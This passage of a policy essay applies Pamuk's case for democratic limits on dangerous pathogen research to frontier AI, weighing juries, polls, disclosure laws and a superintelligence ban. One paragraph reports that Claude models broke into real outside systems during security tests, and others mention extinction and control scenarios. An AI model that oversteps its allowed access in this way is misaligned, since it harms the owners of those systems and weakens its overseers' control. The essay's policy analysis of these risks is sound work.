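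An advisory court cannot ban research, so a legislature would have to pass the ban or a funding agency would have to attach a condition to its grants. The court could give them a way to check whether people still fear the research after receiving accurate information, which an ordinary opinion poll cannot do. If the jurors still oppose the research after hearing both sides, legislators have a new reason to act.

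A dozen jurors are a poor sample of a country, though. For this purpose, it would be better to hold the court's adversarial hearing in front of a convention of several hundred people. This extends Pamuk's proposals, but it fits her reasons for both.

Timing is a harder problem. If policymakers reject a verdict, the research may continue for months before a second court meets, and an accident could happen in that time. A temporary funding pause would prevent this, but then any group with enough signatures could stop a project just by asking for a hearing. One solution would be to pause funding only if independent reviewers agree that an accident could spread beyond the laboratory, even if they disagree about how likely that is.

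Pamuk's reason for keeping the court advisory applies even more strongly to bans. A legal ban takes away a freedom, and randomly chosen jurors, unlike legislators, do not answer to anyone for taking it away.

### What to leave to the experts

When Borel and Rothschild asked whether the public should decide on risky science, Pamuk said yes. Alta Charo said no, but would still give the public a considerable role. People would say, perhaps in surveys, how much they value a benefit and how much risk they can tolerate. Regulators with technical training would then judge the particular technology or experiment. Charo would include specialists in human behaviour, since an accidental release is more dangerous if people are unlikely to follow safety advice.

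Charo's example was gene drives in mosquitoes. A gene drive is a genetic change designed to spread rapidly through a wild population. It could make mosquitoes unable to carry malaria or wipe out the mosquitoes altogether, and some scientists warn of catastrophic effects on ecosystems. Charo feared that misunderstandings like the one about mosquito bites would distort any direct vote on gene drives. Pamuk's warning that ignoring such fears breeds mistrust is plausible, but she offered no evidence of how large the effect is. People can also lose trust if they later learn that a needless ban prolonged deaths from malaria.

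The two disagreed less than their first answers suggested. Pamuk would not put the approval of an individual drug to a vote, and Charo accepted that many questions mix values with technical matters. They still differ over large questions, such as whether to allow heritable gene editing at all. Gain-of-function research raises both large questions and narrow technical ones. Citizens could reasonably decide whether a country should pay anyone to make dangerous viruses more transmissible, while virologists should judge whether a given ferret study would teach us anything new.

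In *CRISPR, APGAR and Cancer Screening* (2026), Stephen John, a philosopher at Cambridge, doubts that the public and experts can divide the work so neatly. If the public states its values first, the experts have to interpret them, because knowing that people want to avoid needless anxiety does not settle whether to screen for breast cancer every two years or every three. If the experts present the facts first, their choice of facts influences what the public says. Jurors who would have cared about unequal access to screening may never think of it if nobody brings it up. John concludes that the public should deliberate less about controversial new technologies and more about familiar ones like screening, and that policymakers can apply the results to the controversial cases.

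The first problem is serious for Charo. A survey might find that people have a low tolerance for catastrophic risk, but regulators would still have to decide whether to believe Fouchier's estimate. The second is a problem for Pamuk. The adversarial hearing helps, because each side wants to mention whatever the other has left out. But both sides might call flu scientists who never think to mention how long poor countries would wait for a vaccine. Letting jurors call their own witnesses would also help.

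John's alternative is less convincing for pathogens because people who discuss screening mostly weigh risks to patients who may benefit. Their judgments are a poor guide to what risks a laboratory may impose on strangers.

Charo also said that insurers can stop research. If a private university negligently allowed a pathogen to escape, it might have to pay for some of the consequences, so an insurer could refuse to cover the work. She added that nobody has settled how this would operate, and that public universities often have special immunities. Pamuk said insurance was what she would think about most after the conversation.

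Insurers have a strong incentive to check safety and could be useful for ordinary accidents, but they are less suited to pandemics. No university could compensate the families of 17 million people, so insurers would leave most of the harm out of their calculations. An insurer's refusal to cover a project would also be a private restriction on research that nobody would have to explain to the public.

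### Judging the funding pause

In 2022 Pamuk complained to Undark that the Obama administration had paused lethal pathogen research and reversed its decision three years later, and that it was very difficult to find any paper trail. In fact, the Obama administration began the pause in October 2014, but the Trump administration lifted it in December 2017.

The complaint about the paper trail is also too strong, since the review had included public meetings and produced Gryphon's assessment and the biosecurity board's conclusions. Pamuk wondered whether the government had decided the research was now safe. The board had not called it safe, and had asked for extra oversight of the riskiest studies.

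Her complaint is fairer about the final decision. The pause ended nineteen months after the board gave its advice, under a new president, so the advice alone cannot explain why officials acted when they did. And because Gryphon did not settle the absolute probability of a pandemic, someone who read its assessment would still not know what risk the government was accepting on the public's behalf.

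The pause meets Pamuk's minimum standard, because one elected president's administration imposed it and another's lifted it. It does much worse on public debate. The New Atlantis describes experts arguing in journals and government offices, largely in technical language, although the question was political. The magazine argues that the virologists thereby brought a crisis of public doubt on themselves. That is probably too simple, since the bitter argument over the origins of Covid would have damaged trust in any case. But a public hearing in 2015 would at least have let people consider the risks before a pandemic and party loyalty shaped their opinions.

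### What the reviewers of Pamuk's book object to

Some of the criticism of *Politics and Expertise* concerns only the court. Stern worries that legislators could ignore its advice, and that interest groups, compromised experts and accusations of bias could turn it into another venue for spin. Levie fears that it might lend legitimacy to extreme views. Pamuk answers that false claims do more damage when nobody refutes them on a respectable public platform. These objections are good reasons to try the court on a small question first, but they do not show that it is wrong for a democracy to restrict research, because a legislature could do that without a court.

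Another debate is about which values scientists should use in their own work. Some philosophers favor democratic values that the scientists' audience would agree on. John rejects this demand in *Against alignment* (2025; abstract on PhilPeople). This is hardly an objection to Pamuk, who also thinks we cannot expect scientists to represent everyone's values and wants political institutions to examine their judgments instead. Kurtulmuş gives a further reason to prefer institutions in *Science-Based Policymaking*. Value judgments in separate studies can reinforce or cancel each other once policymakers combine the results, so someone has to examine the evidence as a whole. A court that hears two rival experts could easily miss these effects.

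Cole's main objection is that Pamuk treats the public as a single agent and says too little about its inequalities and conflicts of interest. If fear can justify a restriction, it matters whose fear it is. Wealthy people might fear a laboratory accident most, while people with poor access to health care might have more to gain from better flu vaccines. Random selection would bring both groups onto a jury, but collecting signatures takes time and money, so the wealthier group would probably still choose the questions. A public body should therefore ask who is afraid and who would lose from a restriction before it counts public fear as a reason for one.

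Cole complains about the influence of industry as well as the military, and Levie finds a similar gap concerning the growing share of privately funded research. This may be the most important objection in practice. Where private money pays for most of the dangerous work, a funding pause achieves little, and a democracy that wants to restrict it will usually have to meet the higher standard for a legal ban.

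## Applying the argument to frontier AI development

Companies pay for most work on frontier AI, the most capable general AI models, so a government could not restrict it by withholding grants. Pamuk has not proposed such a restriction. She has discussed AI several times, mostly in connection with other questions.

### What Pamuk has said about AI

Pamuk's usual example is killer robots. Her chapter on dangerous research in *Politics and Expertise* begins with a 2015 open letter in which over a thousand AI and robotics experts called for a ban on such weapons before anyone could deploy them. She refers to rogue AI that destroys humanity only in passing, as one of the disasters that can dominate the public imagination. She separately mentions the 2014 funding pause as a decision that experts made without the public.

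In the 2024 podcast, the hosts, Borel and Rothschild, listed work towards artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people at most intellectual tasks) as risky science. Pamuk herself talked about geoengineering, gene editing and pathogens.

Pamuk's 2023 essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Judgment* is about which decisions people should hand over to AI. One of the two books it reviews is by Brian Cantwell Smith, who thinks AI can calculate but lacks judgment, because it has no commitment to the world its calculations describe. Smith would use it only where people are prepared to take responsibility for every step. Pamuk answers that people often lack judgment too, and that the frequency and severity of each one's mistakes matter more. She thinks some decisions might go better without a human, since AI did not "for now" seem cruel, manipulative or self-interested.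 She was describing the systems of 2023, and the essay does not discuss whether anyone should build stronger ones.

None of these works applies the argument about pathogens to frontier AI, and no title on the University of Oxford list of her publications suggests that another does. Applying it to AI therefore extends her argument in a way she might not accept.

### Where the harm would arise

In the book, Pamuk limits her argument to technologies with three features:

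- They promise large benefits but could do serious harm, and there is a scientifically plausible way for them to cause a catastrophe.
- Nobody can assign probabilities to the outcomes, or even be sure what all the possible outcomes are.
- Their effects would be broad, perhaps irreversible, and would reach people who never chose to use them.

Like flu research, frontier AI development can clearly affect people who take no part in it. Someone who never uses a chatbot would still have to live with whatever a superintelligent system (one far more capable than any human) did to the world.

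The timing of harm from AI differs from that of the ferret experiments, where the main worry was an accident during the work. But AI can also do damage before its release. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company Anthropic reported four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. A public body can count such harm, like a laboratory accident, without considering later use.

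But most of the harms people fear from AI would come after the research, and some would not require an accident. Journal of Democracy's *AI's High-Stakes Risks for Democracy* quotes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who warns that a few people in control of superhuman AI would have more power than anyone in history. In that scenario, the AI works as its owners intended. The case for restricting frontier AI therefore depends much more than the H5N1 case did on Pamuk's claim that a democracy may stop research because of how people will later use the results.

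Her defence of that claim applies fairly well to AI companies. She accepts that scientists cannot foresee every use of a discovery, but argues that when the purpose of research is to build a technology, its use is an obvious consequence, and that someone who knowingly imposes an unjustified risk on others is reckless. AI companies build models for people to use, and they have been warned about the risks. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that even leaders of frontier AI companies have called for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up.

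Pamuk also points out that a large geoengineering experiment is hard to distinguish from deployment. The same problem arises when a company uses an unreleased model to work on its own software. A rule that applied only after release would not cover this use.

### How uncertain the danger is

Pamuk would ask for clear and substantial evidence of short-term harms but only a plausible scenario for long-term harms. Experts disagree about whether AI meets even the second standard.

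The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (2026) reports a personal estimate by Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on making AI act as people intend) at Anthropic. He put the risk of human extinction within a decade above 10%, though he judged current models to be low-risk. Spread evenly over ten years, 10% is about 1% a year, roughly nine times the highest annual pandemic risk that Lipsitch and Inglesby calculated for one flu laboratory. Extinction would also be far worse than a pandemic.

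In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) critically examines the reasoning behind the most confident predictions of disaster. These predictions depend on a chain of three events: AI rapidly improves itself, it becomes superintelligent as a result, and its aims prove lethal to people. The chance of disaster depends heavily on how likely each event is to follow from the one before, and nobody has the data to choose between, say, 50% and 10%. If each event had a 50% chance, the chance of disaster would be 12.5%, close to Hubinger's figure, while a 10% chance for each would make it 0.1%.

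The flu estimates were even further apart, but both started from records of laboratory infections, and critics could check them step by step. Nobody has built superintelligence, so it has no comparable record. That makes frontier AI a better example than H5N1 of the uncertainty Pamuk describes, but it also makes the experts' numbers weaker evidence. A public body should treat Hubinger's figure as an informed warning rather than a measurement. The figure still deserves some weight because it does not obviously serve his employer's interests, whereas Fouchier's low estimate supported his own experiments.

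### What the public fears

Most Americans think AI is developing too fast. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) put the share at 64%, with 27% content with the pace and 8% finding it too slow. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found almost the same share, 63%, in February. YouGov (2026) found the worry across party lines, among 71% of Democrats, 66% of Republicans and 59% of independents.

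People can dislike the pace of AI without fearing a catastrophe. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders that his main concern was job losses, including his own, and that he could picture self-driving trucks running day and night. A government could respond by regulating the trucks or helping the drivers, without stopping any research.

A September 2026 Quinnipiac poll comes closer to measuring the fear that matters for Pamuk's argument. In it, 73% of respondents were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, according to Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026). The article also compared five surveys, and in each one more Americans were negative than positive about AI.

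However, respondents can say they are somewhat concerned without considering any tradeoff. In a Fox News poll, eight in ten voters chose careful development to manage the risks over rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. This is better evidence because the question included a tradeoff, but careful development can mean many things short of a ban.

Pamuk thinks a society should check whether its fears fit the evidence before acting on them, even when those fears are widespread. If the evidence is inconclusive, she thinks the society may reasonably either act on a fear it has examined or wait. She also rejects the precautionary principle as a general rule for new technologies, because it treats fear as the right attitude to every uncertain technology, while people are sometimes willing to take a risk in the hope of something better.

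The polls cannot show whether people would still want a restriction on AI after examining their fears. A citizens' convention could, but the public is rarely invited to one. Noema's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* criticizes a recent statement on AI for calling on economists, policymakers and technology leaders while mentioning society only as a beneficiary.

People who fear AI may not trust the government to restrict it. In another Fox News poll, 63% of voters lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly. The Fox News poll on careful development also found voters divided over who should oversee AI, with 28% choosing the technology industry, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. If people don't trust whoever enforces a restriction, it may do little to relieve the anxiety that helped justify it.

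### Which restriction would fit

Withholding grants would not work, so a government would have to pass laws. Two American states have begun by requiring companies to disclose information. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) describes both laws. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, will require developers with over $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The maximum fine for a first violation in New York is $1 million, which is 0.2% of that revenue threshold.

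Pamuk uses "restricting research" to mean pauses, bans and rules intended to slow the work greatly, so she would probably not count disclosure laws as restrictions. These laws are still useful because incident reports could eventually provide the kind of accident record that Lipsitch and Inglesby had for flu laboratories. Their weakness is that companies write their own safety frameworks. *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, draws on the history of nuclear weapons and biotechnology to argue that self-policing by technical experts is never enough.

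The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025, goes much further. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable, and strong public support. This would in effect give scientists and the public a veto each. The two conditions are close to the protections Pamuk finds in medical research, where experts must first judge a trial safe enough and the patient may still refuse to take part.

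The public's veto fits Pamuk's argument well, but the demand for consensus is harder to defend. Flu scientists have argued about the ferret experiments since 2011 without agreeing, and requiring consensus before lifting a ban could keep it in place long after most experts had changed their minds. Pamuk also wants scientists to disagree openly, which they may be less willing to do if their disagreement has the force of law. A ban that expired on a fixed date unless the legislature renewed it would avoid both problems.

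Democracies have good reason to decide early whether to allow the pursuit of artificial general intelligence (AGI) at all. Seth Lazar and Alex Pascal raise this question in a policy brief for Harvard's Ash Center, noting that the people trying to build AGI expect to succeed in two to five years and that the public may miss its chance to influence the outcome. Pamuk makes a similar case against always waiting for more research. Like Andow, she expects projects to become harder to abandon the longer they run. Companies that expect to profit will also pressure regulators, and they are likely to succeed when the gains go to a few firms and nobody yet knows who will be harmed.

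Pamuk wrote this about geoengineering and killer robots, and it shows that she has more to say about industry than Cole's review suggests. Her argument applies at least as well to frontier AI. It may be too late to apply it to current models, since many people and businesses already rely on them. Nobody yet relies on superintelligence, so a ban would be less disruptive now than later.

A ban on superintelligence would restrict largely commercial freedom. Pamuk distinguishes research that aims to understand nature from research that aims to produce a technology, and a company training a model for sale is mostly doing the latter. Governments already require companies to show that drugs are safe before selling them. A university scientist who studies how existing models work has a much stronger claim to freedom of inquiry, and the ban could exempt that work.

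### The case against limits

Pamuk could doubt that killer robots had any benefits, but frontier AI obviously has some. The same model might help a chemist find a drug and a criminal break into a hospital's computers, and developers cannot easily produce the first ability without the second. A ban on more capable models would therefore stop their good uses along with the bad ones, whereas a funding agency can turn down one ferret study without affecting the rest of flu research.

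The loss from a ban on superintelligence would be smaller than it first appears, because people would keep the models they already have. As with the ferret experiments, the loss is only what the dangerous work would add to the safer alternatives, though for superintelligence that could be a great deal. If it would have cured a common cancer ten years sooner, many people would die because of the ban, and nobody could identify them.

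The philosopher Don Howard, in *Apocalyptomania*, objects to letting a remote chance of annihilation outweigh every benefit. He argues that every innovation carries a tiny risk of some unimagined disaster, so this reasoning would rule out all innovation. He has criticised the debate about gain-of-function research on the same grounds. Pamuk can reply that she asks for a scientifically plausible route to catastrophe, which most innovations do not have. This reply depends on the route being plausible, so if critics showed that one step in the route from superintelligence to catastrophe could not happen, Howard's objection would succeed against a ban on superintelligence.

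Some people who warn against regulation have money at stake. The investor Peter Thiel was among the first to say that fear-driven overregulation of AI could do more harm than good. New Humanist's *He who fights monsters and AI* observes that his investments in AI companies made this warning easy to dismiss, but says it deserves attention anyway. That seems right, since a financial interest is a reason to check an argument carefully but doesn't make it false.

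Rival countries are a more serious difficulty. Ortutay and Sanders report that President Trump has opposed slowing down because China might gain an advantage. The public seems less concerned about this. Slightly under half of the adults in the AP-NORC survey thought it highly important for the government to prioritise competing with China, compared with about eight in ten for keeping AI under human control. But public opinion does not change what a Chinese laboratory would do. Flu research can also move abroad, but a lead in AI might give one country much power over another, which a lead in ferret studies does not.

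AI is easier to control than flu research in one respect. Training a frontier model takes large data centres full of specialised chips, which are harder to hide than a virology laboratory, so governments that agreed on a limit could inspect them. According to Tech Policy Press, American and Chinese officials have returned to talks on AI, but its capabilities change very quickly and are difficult to measure. Inspectors who counted the chips might still not know what the resulting model can do.

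Until the two countries agree, the danger of falling behind is a good reason not to halt all frontier work in one of them. It is a weaker reason to build superintelligence first. If nobody could control such a system, the country that built it would be in as much danger as its rivals.

A legislature would also have to define what it was restricting. The 2014 pause named particular viruses, so reviewers could often tell from a proposal whether the research was covered. AI developers may discover what a model can do only after they have trained it, and there is no agreed test for superintelligence. A law can use a substitute such as company revenue, as the RAISE Act does, but a small firm that found a cheaper way to build a dangerous model would then be exempt. A limit on the computing power used in training would track the danger more closely, though lawmakers would have to revise it as methods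 improved.

Staged approval, which Callies suggested for geoengineering, might work better than a single definition. Before each much larger training run, a developer would show independent reviewers how its last model had behaved and what safeguards it had added. The reviewers could halt development at the first model whose behaviour the developer could not explain or control. A legislature would still need to tell them how much risk to accept, and the developer's tests would have to detect the danger before the model could cause it.
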